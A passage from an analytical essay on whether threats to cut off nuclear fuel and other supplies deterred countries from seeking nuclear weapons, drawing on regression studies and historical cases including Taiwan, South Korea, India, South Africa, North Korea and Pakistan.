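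Miller ran nine regressions, using three measures of nuclear power and adding controls for wealth, industry, alliances and disputes with other states. In seven of the nine, nuclear power was associated with fewer weapons programmes, but none of the estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the model with the lowest p-value, dropping Iran raised it from 0.09 to 0.26. Iran is a doubtful case anyway, because work on its power reactor had stopped when it began its weapons programme. When Miller accounted for wealth and industry, countries with a reactor in operation or under construction had 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but that estimate is also very uncertain. Countries with a substantial industrial base had about seven times the odds of those without one.

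Miller acknowledges that the small number of cases limits what the regressions can detect. He takes the near-zero result to mean that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. This is plausible, but the result would be the same if both effects were weak. The regressions are stronger evidence against the claim that nuclear power spreads the bomb than for the claim that fuel dependence prevents it.

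Miller also lists 28 countries that had nuclear power programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a weapon. The number overstates the evidence somewhat. Czechoslovakia appears alongside the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and seven of the 28 inherited their reactors at independence. Austria, Cuba, the Philippines and Poland never got their reactors running. Several others belonged to the Soviet bloc, where Moscow supplied the fuel and took it back once spent, so they had little to fear from an American cut-off. Only four of the 28 (Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia) are known to have seriously considered a weapon, and the rest may well have been like state F.

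### Sweden and Japan

The regressions do not test the fuel mechanism directly, so Miller looked for it in four countries that had some reason to want a bomb. The Swedish case shows most clearly how dependence can develop. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons programme, with electricity as the main product and plutonium as a by-product.

By the early 1960s the plan was in trouble. Swedish reactors used heavy water from the United States, and making plutonium for bombs with it would have violated the spirit of the two countries' cooperation agreement. Sweden also needed a plant to separate the plutonium, but its power programme was too small to justify one commercially before 1975. By 1963 officials had concluded that light-water reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. This fuel was cheap partly because Washington kept its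 price low to encourage such choices. The new reactors would produce plutonium less suited to weapons, and their fuel would bring American inspections.

Sweden thus became more dependent on the United States through a series of sensible purchases. Miller considers this dependence an important reason for Sweden's decision not to build a bomb, though other considerations also played a part. Sweden is a better example of fuel dependence than of a standing commitment, because the main decisions came more than a decade before Congress passed its laws.

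Japan built up nuclear power from the 1960s to reduce its reliance on imported energy, and later planned to reuse plutonium from its spent fuel. Its nuclear industry had a strong interest in keeping foreign trade open. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, industry officials opposed even discussing a Japanese weapon, because the discussion might endanger their reprocessing plans. Their opposition suggests that a supply threat can give influential people in the buyer's country a business reason to oppose a bomb. But Japan also had American protection and a public strongly opposed to nuclear weapons, so it might have decided against a bomb even without any threat to its fuel supply.

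The other two cases are Taiwan and South Korea, where Washington applied pressure through both fuel supplies and security ties. All four countries were friendly to the United States, which made them unusually likely to give way. Miller therefore presents them as a check on whether the mechanism is plausible rather than as proof.

### Ways round the threat

A government that foresees a fuel cut-off can choose technology that leaves it less exposed. France built reactors that ran without imported enriched fuel and produced both electricity and plutonium for its bombs. South Africa used its civilian programme to justify an enrichment plant, and then enriched uranium for weapons. Both countries acquired nuclear weapons, although France began before the United States had a firm policy against new nuclear powers.

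Other governments did without nuclear power altogether, so a fuel cut-off gave no leverage over them. Israel, North Korea and Syria all built reactors in secret, and Iraq worked on enrichment largely unnoticed after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. In 1983, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend heavily on a reactor supplied from abroad. Gas centrifuges make the secret route easier, because a country of modest skill can build them and they give off few signs that outsiders can detect.

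A country may also stop just short of a weapon. Miller cites data on 21 countries, 15 of them with nuclear power programmes, that developed enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring a bomb. He suggests that fear of sanctions is one reason some of them went no further. If he is right, the threat succeeded only partly, because a country with such a plant could build a bomb fairly quickly.

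The threat may also work less well on the countries now considering nuclear power. Miller considered whether countries choose nuclear power because they have little interest in weapons or because they are easy to pressure. He found that countries with nuclear power traded less openly than others and were less likely to receive American aid, so they did not seem especially vulnerable in general, though they were more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally. The regressions control for alliances, but they cannot control for a government's private lack of interest in a bomb.

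### Programmes already under way

If the threat deters mainly before a programme starts, suppliers need another policy for the states it fails to deter. In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics compared ten policies, including sanctions, military threats, aid and nuclear cooperation agreements, that foreign governments used towards countries with weapons programmes between 1945 and 2012. Petrovics recorded whether each country expanded or cut back its enrichment and reprocessing plants the following year. This picks up changes that a study of final outcomes would miss. Iran, for example, froze its enrichment programme during talks with European governments in 2003 and resumed it in 2005.

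Countries with a nuclear cooperation agreement cut back their plants in 12.2 percent of years, compared with 5.1 percent for countries without one. After accounting for the other policies and the period, Petrovics still found that an agreement raised the odds of a cutback by about 80 percent, a statistically significant result. Countries under sanctions over their nuclear activities cut back less often than others and expanded slightly more often, in 16.4 percent of years compared with 14.4 percent.

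Petrovics concludes that coercion can backfire by convincing a government that it needs a bomb for protection. The evidence for this is weaker for sanctions than for military force. After controlling for the other policies, sanctions have no statistically significant effect on whether a state expands or cuts back its programme. Military confrontations make both more likely. These results are consistent with Miller's finding that sanctions rarely stop an existing programme, but they do not show that sanctions make matters worse.

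Cooperation agreements may also be less effective than they appear. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China account for 58 of the 103 years in the study in which a country cut back its plants. Britain may close an old reprocessing plant without intending to give up its bombs. If the main analysis includes such closures, they could make it look as if agreements persuade countries to disarm. Suppliers may also be more willing to sign agreements with governments that have already decided to hold back.

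Researchers disagree about whether nuclear cooperation agreements encourage new weapons programmes. Fuhrmann's earlier work found that countries with these agreements were more likely to pursue weapons, because the agreements spread knowledge and equipment. A later study cited by Petrovics found that the agreements discourage weapons programmes. An agreement could have both effects, since it helps a country develop its nuclear industry but also gives it a supply that it could lose.

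In his book, Miller considers inducements less effective than sanctions at stopping a programme. Coe thinks the two should work under similar conditions, because a promised benefit makes restraint more attractive just as a threatened loss makes a weapon less attractive. He argues that inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive the benefits even if they continued their programmes. A supplier that offers fuel for compliance must therefore be willing to withhold it if the state does not comply.

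### Fuel or sanctions in general?

The evidence for deterrence in Miller's global study concerns a state's whole relationship with the United States. His measure of dependence includes trade, aid and troops, but not imported reactor fuel. The laws that took effect from 1976 began with the threat of losing aid, and the Non-Proliferation Act added a mandatory cut-off of nuclear exports two years later. A country that gave up the idea of a bomb because it feared losing American weapons would count in favour of his theory, even if it had no nuclear power stations.

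The 2017 study comes closer to isolating the effect of fuel supply, but it groups together all countries with nuclear power, even though a fuel cut-off would hurt some more than others. In Miller's data, only Argentina was operating a power reactor when it began a weapons programme, and scholars still argue about whether it ever intended to build a bomb. Argentina's reactor used natural uranium, so it did not depend on foreign enrichment. So no country in the data started a weapons programme while running its power stations on imported enriched uranium.

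The absence of new weapons programmes among countries that relied on imported enriched fuel is weak support for the fuel threat, because it could easily be luck. Miller's sample contains 592 country-years with a power reactor in operation. If the chance of starting a programme were the same as in countries without a reactor, 0.25 percent a year, we would expect only one or two new programmes in all those years.

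The American share of the fuel and reactor market has also shrunk since the period Miller studied. In 2017 about 60 reactors were under construction worldwide, and American companies had won only four export sales among them. Russia had become the dominant exporter. Miller points out that the United States can still threaten a country's access to finance and trade, and can press other suppliers to stop deliveries, as it pressed them to join the sanctions on Iran before the 2015 agreement. Such pressure might deter a government as effectively as a fuel cut-off once did, but it would depend much more on American power outside the nuclear industry.

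## What happened when suppliers threatened or carried out a cut-off?

In the 1970s Taiwan and South Korea each tried to buy a plant for extracting plutonium, and both backed down when the United States put their nuclear power programmes at risk. Both also relied on American military protection, so it is hard to know whether they feared losing that protection or their nuclear power programmes. India, South Africa and North Korea did lose supplies, and none gave up its nuclear plans to get the supplies back.

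### Taiwan's promises, 1973 to 1978

Taiwan's leaders became interested in a nuclear bomb after China began testing its own in 1964. In 1969 they bought a research reactor from Canada, the same type India would use for its 1974 nuclear explosion. American intelligence analysts estimated in 1972 that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The plutonium would first have to be chemically separated from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. Most of Taiwan's disputes with Washington over the next sixteen years concerned its attempts to acquire a reprocessing plant.

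William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published many of the American cables. His *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (1999) describes a dispute in early 1973 over a small reprocessing plant that Taiwan hoped to buy from a West German company. The American ambassador warned that the plant could jeopardise the island's nuclear power industry and even its wider economy. In February Taiwan's foreign minister told him that the government had decided against the purchase. The German company had already pulled out under pressure from its own government, so Taiwan may have given up nothing. The United States still rewarded Taiwan for the decision. According to a State Department cable from March, Richard Sneider, a senior American diplomat, passed on his government's appreciation and offered to cooperate on nuclear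 projects, including by supplying fuel and equipment.

The same thing happened four more times in the next five years, as Burr (2007) shows in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*.

| Date of promise | What had made Washington suspicious | What Taiwan told the Americans |
|---|---|---|
| November 1973 | Talks with Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant | It had dropped the idea of buying one |
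| September 1976 | New talks about buying a plant, and signs of secret work at Taiwan's nuclear research institute | It would do nothing further related to reprocessing |
| April 1977 | Contact with a Dutch company about reprocessing, and an opening in the research reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover | It would suspend the reactor, close its plutonium laboratory and end all work leading to weapons material |
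| September 1978 | Research on enriching uranium with lasers | It was doing no work on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, and had no intention of developing a weapon |

American officials rarely trusted Taiwan's promises for long. In November 1976, two months after Taiwan renounced reprocessing, Ambassador Leonard Unger told his Taiwanese counterpart that Taiwan might not be keeping its word, though he admitted that his information was "not all that firm", according to the State Department's *ROC Nuclear Intentions* (1976). (ROC stands for the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name.) Burr describes a widespread suspicion in Washington that some Taiwanese scientists and technicians wanted to continue the work regardless of what their leaders had promised.

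Washington therefore asked for more each time. In 1976 it asked Taiwan to end reprocessing. On 28 March 1977 Unger handed Premier Chiang Ching-kuo a note demanding that Taiwan put every nuclear facility under the safeguards in its cooperation agreement with the United States, suspend the research reactor and hand over all its plutonium. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Taiwan accepted on 12 April with one minor exception. President Carter wrote "Good" in the margin of his national security adviser's report that the crackdown had worked.

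Because the reactor was suspended, Washington could offer a restart in return for Taiwan meeting its terms, which it set out in December 1977 in the State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977). Taiwan would pay to ship all the spent fuel to a site chosen by the United States. Until then the IAEA would measure the fuel and seal it in dry storage, often enough that the cooling pond never held more than about 50 spent fuel elements, a quarter of the reactor's load. American officials would have unlimited access to all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities. If research showed that the reactor could run on a fuel less suited to making plutonium, the United States was prepared to supply it. Taiwan knew what it had to do to get its reactor back, but few of the texts from that period specified how a violator could get supplies restored.

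Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in March 1978, and that July an American team learned of Taiwan's laser enrichment research. The technique was still experimental, and American officials conceded that some of the work might fall in a "grey area". But Taiwan had secretly agreed in 1977 to end activities "leading to" an enrichment capability, and the officials thought the research would almost unavoidably violate that promise. The broad wording made it risky for Taiwan to do even research that stopped just short of enrichment.

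In September, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang, by now president, in a letter included in the State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978). Vance accepted that Taiwan had not deliberately evaded its commitments. But he warned that the research had raised serious doubts about whether Washington could support a pending export licence for further power reactors, and that another such episode would "require consideration of termination of nuclear exports". The covering instructions to Unger cited the new Act, but the letter still left Washington free to consider termination and decide against it.

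Chiang was angrier than Unger had ever seen him and refused to discuss the letter, but he gave the assurances within a week. A State Department briefing soon afterwards found no evidence of a weapons programme, though it recommended close scrutiny of some projects. Either the threat had worked or there had been less to stop than the Americans feared.

### Nuclear supply and military protection

American officials explicitly threatened to cut off nuclear exports to Taiwan, whose diplomatic isolation would have made them harder and slower to replace. The United States was the main supplier of enriched uranium for Taiwan's power reactors. Taiwan could have turned to Canadian power reactors, which run on natural uranium, but Charles Van Doren of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that Canada no longer recognised Taiwan's government and presumably could not sign a nuclear agreement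 with it. When West German companies tried to sell reactors to Taiwan in 1980, Bonn consulted Washington, and American officials drew up the conditions for the sale.

On the other hand, Taiwan had little nuclear electricity to lose in 1978. Its first power reactor had started up only the year before, and the rest were still under construction or on order. A cut-off would mainly have wasted a great deal of money and upset plans for the 1980s.

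In *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (2007), Burr gives more weight to military dependence, arguing that American protests would have been less effective without it. The 1972 intelligence estimate had likewise predicted that Taiwan would think long and hard before risking its security relationship with Washington. Chiang seems to have largely agreed, complaining that the United States could treat Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate" because of the island's vulnerability and the two countries' unique relationship.

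On 1 January 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. If the treaty alone had been restraining Taiwan, Taiwan's commitment to its nuclear promises should then have weakened. At a defence symposium that month one senior official did call for nuclear weapons, saying that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", though others opposed him. But in May an American team found the staff of the research institute "highly cooperative" and apparently came across no suspicious research. Nuclear supply may have helped to keep them cooperative. This is only a rough test, because the treaty stayed in force until the end of the year, the United States went on supplying arms, and Taiwan had even more reason to keep the support that remained.

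Both kinds of dependence probably mattered, but dependence for protection seems to have mattered more, because a nuclear supplier with no security role could hardly have sent inspectors to a customer's laboratories year after year.

### Taiwan tries again

Washington had made shipping out the spent fuel one of its conditions for restarting the reactor, but the shipments took years to arrange, and the two sides did not agree on a removal project until June 1982. According to a March 1986 State Department memo released by the National Security Archive, Taiwan had about 2,000 spent fuel rods, and the reactor was discharging another 180 a year. Taiwan still had the raw material for a plutonium stockpile, and in 1987 it started building another facility to separate the plutonium.

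By then Taiwan's six American-designed power reactors were producing close to half of its electricity, so the yearly loss in the deterrence formula had risen steeply. People in the nuclear establishment went ahead anyway, most likely because they did not expect anyone to find out.

In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, defected to the United States, as Cheung recounts in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. American officials soon visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Washington demanded that it dismantle the hot cell and shut the reactor, and by March Taiwan had stopped the work and closed the reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

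It is unclear what Washington threatened this time. Burr was still waiting in 2007 for documents on its demands to the new president, Lee Teng-hui. But the result suggests that the earlier pressure had helped. The article behind ISIS's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* describes how the United States made Taiwan return American-supplied plutonium and dismantle its plutonium facilities in the 1970s, and calls these constraints essential. Because of them, Taiwan had to start building again in 1987, which gave the Americans time to stop it.

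### South Korea and the French plant

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. In 1975 his government agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles. South Korea joined the NPT that spring, so the plant would have operated under safeguards and buying it broke no rules.

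No standing commitment covered South Korea's purchase of a French reprocessing plant either. Congress did not pass its first law penalising imports of reprocessing equipment until mid-1976. But South Korea was building its first power reactor with American equipment and wanted to finance a second with loans from the US Export-Import Bank, a government lender that finances American exports. American officials told it that the loans depended on dropping the French plant.

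The South Koreans held out for several months, arguing that inspections would keep the plant peaceful. In December 1975 Sneider, by then ambassador in Seoul, asked them to consider what they were putting at risk. He mentioned American technology and finance, which no other country could match, and then the whole partnership, including its political and security side. South Korea cancelled the contract in January 1976.

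Other suppliers made Washington's task easier. Canada was about to sell South Korea a reactor that ran on natural uranium, which would have reduced South Korea's need for American fuel, but Canada also insisted that South Korea give up reprocessing. France did not object to the cancellation as long as its company received compensation. If either country had offered to replace American supplies, the threat to the loans would have been less effective.

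South Korea had a good deal to lose commercially. It had almost no oil, oil prices had quadrupled in the winter of 1973 to 1974, and the government planned to rely heavily on nuclear power. It might have found French or West German finance for another reactor after a delay of some years, but it could not have found another ally willing to station some 40,000 troops on its territory. Sneider raised both possible losses in the same conversation, so we cannot tell how the threat to the reactor would have worked by itself.

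The cancellation did not immediately end the weapons programme either. According to a 1978 CIA report, Park ordered its suspension in December 1976, nearly a year later. But the cancellation did deprive him of his easiest source of plutonium before the plant was built. Washington could not always rely on stopping such sales, because when France also backed out of selling a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, Pakistan enriched uranium instead.

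### India and the fuel for Tarapur

The two American reactors at Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay, opened in 1969. In a 1963 agreement, the United States had promised to sell India all the enriched uranium the reactors needed for thirty years. In return, India had agreed to use no other fuel there and to accept safeguards on the station.

India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 used plutonium from a different reactor, supplied by Canada. Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation within days and ended it permanently two years later. The United States delayed a shipment to Tarapur, but resumed deliveries after India promised not to use the station's fuel for explosives. India had kept its promises at Tarapur, and the 1963 agreement did not make an explosion elsewhere a reason to stop supply.

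The Non-Proliferation Act banned exports to countries that explode a nuclear device, but the ban did not affect India because its test had taken place before the Act became law. Section 128 of the amended Atomic Energy Act did affect India. It required importers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and it applied to existing customers after a two-year grace period. India had never agreed to such safeguards, and had refused to join the NPT largely because it objected to inspections that the five recognised nuclear powers did not have to accept.

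The Indian government and the law's supporters accused each other of changing the deal. India argued that a contract running to 1993 bound the United States to keep supplying fuel, regardless of what Congress later decided. The law's supporters replied that every shipment had always needed an American licence, and that they could not justify fuelling the reactors of a country that kept part of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors.

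India also threatened to treat an American fuel cut-off as a breach of the agreement. It could then claim the right to end safeguards at Tarapur and reprocess more than ten years' worth of spent fuel. The United States might therefore have lost the few inspections it had secured, although the cut-off was intended to extend them.

This worried Washington enough to keep supplying the fuel. In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused two licences for Tarapur. Carter overruled it in June. That September the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block him, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let the shipments proceed. Two years later the Reagan administration and India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, agreed that France would take over the supply, which it did from 1983. The safeguards at Tarapur remained in place.

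India lost very little when American fuel stopped. The United States had helped arrange for France to take over as supplier, so the reactors never had to shut down for lack of fuel, and they made up less than 2 percent of India's generating capacity. When France began to require safeguards on all of India's nuclear facilities in the 1990s, China and then Russia supplied the fuel instead. India did not accept those safeguards. It kept the option of building nuclear weapons and tested them in 1998.

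Canada's withdrawal hurt more, slowing India's nuclear power programme by some years, but Canada also lost its influence over how the programme developed afterwards. India had to finish a half-built Canadian power reactor in Rajasthan by itself, and did not get it running until 1981. It then built more reactors to much the same design, using its own uranium and without safeguards.

### South Africa makes its own

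The United States supplied South Africa's SAFARI-1 research reactor, which started up in 1965, and the highly enriched uranium to run it. In the mid-1970s it stopped sending the fuel. The United States had also contracted to enrich uranium for Koeberg, South Africa's first nuclear power station, which a French-led consortium was building. After 1978 it would not license the fuel exports unless South Africa accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including a new enrichment plant at Valindaba.

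South Africa refused and found fuel in other ways. Operators ran the research reactor at reduced power to stretch the remaining supply until, in the early 1980s, Valindaba could provide uranium for new fuel. For Koeberg, the state electricity company bought enriched uranium that a Swiss utility no longer needed and had it made into fuel in France. The plant began producing electricity in 1984. A bomb attack by the African National Congress in December 1982 seems to have delayed it more than the missing American fuel did.

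Valindaba also produced the uranium for South Africa's nuclear weapons. The American cut-off does not explain the turn to enrichment and bombs, because South Africa had begun enriching uranium and preparing for a bomb before it had to replace American fuel. The government announced its enrichment process in 1970, and the first part of the plant was running by 1974, before the Americans withheld anything. In 1977 Soviet and American satellites photographed what appeared to be a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert.

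The cut-off may still have made matters worse. It gave the government a respectable civilian reason for the plant, since a country that could not buy reactor fuel would want to make its own. It also left the United States with less to offer. Waldo Stumpf, who later headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, argued that isolating a country like this could be counterproductive. His position gave him some reason to blame outsiders, but by the early 1980s the United States was indeed offering fuel that South Africa could get elsewhere.

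South Africa built six bombs. In 1989, President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them, and the country joined the NPT in 1991. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and white rule was unlikely to last. Broader economic sanctions had probably contributed to that political change, but the Koeberg nuclear power plant had been running for five years without American fuel.

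### North Korea's heavy fuel oil

North Korea's supplier withheld oil rather than uranium. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. In exchange, an American-led consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would build it two power reactors and deliver 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The oil was meant to replace electricity from the reactors that North Korea had stopped running or building.

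The agreement named no penalty for a breach, though the oil clearly depended on the freeze. Congress later barred American payments for the oil unless the president certified that North Korea was complying or waived the requirement. In early 2002 President George W. Bush declined to certify compliance but issued a waiver to keep the oil flowing. North Korea could have concluded either that its deliveries were at risk or that Washington would always find a way to continue them.

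In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. On 14 November KEDO's board suspended oil deliveries from December and said further deliveries would depend on North Korea completely dismantling the enrichment programme.

On 12 December North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze, citing the loss of the oil. Later that month it broke the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Soon afterwards it restarted its small reactor and began to reprocess about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs.

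The cut-off looks like the cause of the breakdown because the freeze had lasted eight years and North Korea made its announcement only four weeks after KEDO's decision. The supplies were also promised in exchange for the freeze, so North Korea had an obvious reason to end it once they were cut off.

But North Korea's explanation that it needed the electricity is hard to believe. Burning 500,000 tonnes of heavy oil a year in an ordinary power station would yield about 200 megawatts continuously. The reactor that North Korea restarted had a nominal output of five megawatts, far too little to replace the oil, but it could produce plutonium. North Korea also reprocessed the stored fuel and expelled the inspectors, and neither step generated electricity.

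North Korea had also begun seeking enrichment equipment while the oil was still arriving, so the cut-off cannot have created its interest in a bomb. Its leaders had other reasons to want one in the winter of 2002. Bush had named their country in an "axis of evil" with Iraq and Iran, and the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. They may have decided that they needed a deterrent soon and used the oil cut-off as a pretext.

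The cut-off probably affected the timing of North Korea's weapons programme but not its aim. If the oil had continued, North Korea might have kept the fuel rods under seal for another year or two while it worked on enrichment, but KEDO's members would have been supplying a government they believed was cheating. Stopping the oil punished North Korea for an enrichment programme that was probably still years from producing a bomb, and gave it an excuse to resume a plutonium programme that could produce one within months.

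India's threat to end safeguards at Tarapur relied on the same weakness. When a supplier provides deliveries in exchange for a particular restraint, the recipient can claim that a cut-off releases it from that restraint. Drafters can reduce this risk by stating in the agreement that inspections and limits remain binding after supply stops, but a government that has expelled the inspectors is unlikely to comply with such a clause.

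### How the cases compare

The substitution times in the table are rough estimates. The United States never carried out its threats against Taiwan and South Korea, so nobody knows how long they would have needed to find substitutes.

| Case | What the supplier provided | What it had announced | What it threatened or withdrew | Substitution time | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1976–1978 | American reactors and enriched fuel | Private warnings from 1973; US law from 1978 | Threatened to end nuclear exports | Probably years, given its isolation | Closed facilities and gave broader promises |
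| Taiwan, 1988 | The same, for six working reactors | US law and the earlier warnings | Unclear | Probably years | Stopped building the plutonium facility and shut the research reactor |
| South Korea, 1975–1976 | American reactors and loans | No law; warnings during the dispute | Threatened the loans and the wider partnership | Some years for reactors; no substitute for American troops | Cancelled the French plant and later suspended weapons work |
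| India, 1974–1983 | American fuel for Tarapur | Nothing about tests in the 1963 agreement; new condition in 1978 | Withdrew the fuel, with a French replacement | Almost none | Kept its other facilities closed to inspectors |
| South Africa, from the mid-1970s | Research reactor fuel; enriched uranium for Koeberg | No penalty at first; US law from 1978 | Withdrew both | About five years for research fuel; less for Koeberg | Made or bought its own fuel and built six bombs |
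| North Korea, 2002–2003 | Heavy fuel oil | No stated penalty in the agreement; conditions in US funding laws | Withdrew the oil | No full replacement, but China supplied other oil | Ended the freeze, expelled inspectors and left the NPT |

The threats succeeded against two governments that still had to build or buy an important part of what they needed to make a bomb and had few other suppliers. India, South Africa and North Korea could continue without the missing supply because India had already tested a device, South Africa had its own enrichment plant, and North Korea had spent fuel ready for reprocessing. Cutting off these three mostly reduced what the supplier could still offer or inspect.

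The same division would appear even if fuel and finance had made no difference. Taiwan and South Korea were the only two of these countries that the United States protected, and fear of losing that protection might by itself explain their behaviour. Taiwan's cooperation in early 1979, when it knew that its defence treaty would soon end, is the best evidence in these cases that nuclear supply had some effect of its own, but that evidence covers only a few months, and the treaty was still in force during them.

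None of the five cases cleanly tests a standing commitment either. Most of the warnings were private and came after Washington already suspected something, and the 1978 American law passed when the Indian and South African disputes were already under way. Taiwan comes closest, because by 1987 the law was nine years old and Vance had spelled out the possible consequences of another breach. People in Taiwan still began work on a new plutonium plant, and stopped when an informant exposed it.

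Because of the selection effect, these cases do not support a success rate of two in five. The disputes are also well documented because they became public crises or because Washington later released its cables. A government that read the American law in 1978 and quietly dropped its plans would have left much less evidence.

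## Are penalties fixed in advance actually applied?

In South Asia, the United States has applied two sets of penalties that Congress fixed in advance for nuclear misconduct. Under the Pressler amendment of 1985, Pakistan would lose American aid and arms unless the president certified each year that it had no nuclear device. Under the Glenn amendment, any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers would lose aid, arms and credit if it set off a nuclear explosion. Presidents certified Pakistan every year until the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and they needed Pakistan's help less. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, President Clinton applied the Glenn penalties within days, but Congress began loosening them within two months.

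### Pakistan's yearly certificate

The United States had already cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979, because Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant. That December, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Washington wanted to supply the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. In 1981 Congress let the president waive the earlier law for six years, and he offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid and agreed to sell it F-16 fighters.

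By 1984 some senators wanted to end American aid to Pakistan unless it stopped its nuclear work. The Reagan administration preferred a milder amendment, sponsored by Senator Larry Pressler and others. The resulting law, which contained no waiver, required the president to certify in writing every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one.

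The Pressler amendment also reversed the usual default. Under section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act, a president can avoid a cut-off by making no finding, whereas the amendment would stop aid unless he signed a factual claim that others could check.

Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified every year from 1985 to 1989 that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. American intelligence agencies knew for much of this time that Pakistan was close to having a bomb. In July 1987 American agents arrested a Pakistani-born Canadian for trying to buy a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges, and Reagan still certified Pakistan that December. The wording of the law made this easier because the test was whether Pakistan possessed a device, so a president could certify a country that had most of the parts but had not assembled them.

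The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in October 1990 Bush declined to certify. Pakistan lost more than $500 million a year in aid. It also lost 28 finished F-16s, which went into storage in Arizona although Pakistan had already paid hundreds of millions of dollars towards its order.

Pakistan's weapons programme had advanced, which gave Bush a second reason to stop certifying. During a crisis with India over Kashmir in the spring of 1990, American officials concluded that Pakistan had made the cores for several bombs. We can't separate the effect of this from that of the end of the Afghan war, because both happened within about eighteen months. But Pakistan's leaders could reasonably conclude that the penalty had depended on how much Washington needed them, and many Pakistanis still describe the cut-off as a betrayal by an ally that no longer needed them.

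The threat may have had some effect on the programme while the aid lasted. Pakistan did not test a weapon during that time, and in 1989 Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto told Washington that it had stopped producing weapons-grade uranium. A government that wanted to keep its F-16s had good reason to stop just short of possessing a weapon, but much less reason to stop earlier, since the law allowed everything up to that point. After the cut-off Pakistan kept what it had built, which is unsurprising because the penalty came when the work was nearly done.

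### The tests of 1998

Congress passed the Glenn amendment in 1977 and greatly strengthened it in 1994. A country that exploded a nuclear device would lose most American aid, arms sales, government credit and exports of sensitive technology. American banks could no longer lend to its government, and the United States would oppose loans to it from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The president could delay these penalties for thirty days of congressional session but could not waive them.

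India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Clinton imposed the penalties on the 13th. He then telephoned Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times to persuade him not to test, and offered American help if he agreed. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May and received the same penalties.

The US government showed resolve that month. The choice of a nuclear test as the trigger for penalties helped, because seismographs around the world detect nuclear explosions and both governments had proudly announced their tests. No official had to judge whether a breach had happened or decide how to describe it.

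The penalties still failed to deter either country. India prepared a test in late 1995 but called it off after American satellites spotted the work and the US ambassador complained, so the law may have helped delay testing. By 1998 a new government had taken office promising to reconsider India's nuclear policy. India held over $25 billion in foreign reserves and received little American aid, much of it food, which the law exempted. That August an Indian state bank raised about $4 billion from Indians living abroad, enough to replace much of the lost lending.

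Pakistan was much more exposed, with roughly $1 billion in reserves and a heavy dependence on IMF loans. But India's tests had made a Pakistani test far more valuable to Pakistan's leaders, both militarily and in domestic politics. The Pressler amendment had also ended most American military supplies eight years earlier, so Washington could no longer threaten to withdraw them.

Congress soon began to relax the penalties. In July 1998 it exempted credit for food exports, just before Pakistan was due to buy wheat that American farmers wanted to sell. In October it let the president waive most of the other economic penalties for a year, and Clinton did so within weeks. Congress gave him a permanent waiver power in 1999. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining penalties in September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan.

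In return, Clinton's negotiators got announcements from India and Pakistan that they would not test again for the time being, but neither country gave up its weapons. The supplier had also changed how long the loss would last, which is usually assumed to depend on how quickly the target can replace the supply. If the target loses 6 units a year and needs three years to replace the supply, its total loss is 18. If the supplier relents after six months, the loss is 3, which would not deter a breach worth 10 even if detection and punishment were both certain. Certain punishment therefore does little to deter a breach unless the supplier can also commit to how long the punishment will last.

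### The word that triggers a report

The IAEA's Statute requires the Board of Governors to report a state to the Security Council after a finding of non-compliance. This consequence is mild, since the Council need not act, but Board members have still made some effort to avoid it.

In February 1993, the IAEA Board of Governors censured North Korea without using the word "non-compliance". After the Board found North Korea in non-compliance in April, the UN Security Council reacted mildly. It first issued a statement of concern and then, Mutalov recounts, passed a resolution that merely "called upon" North Korea to reconsider leaving the NPT.

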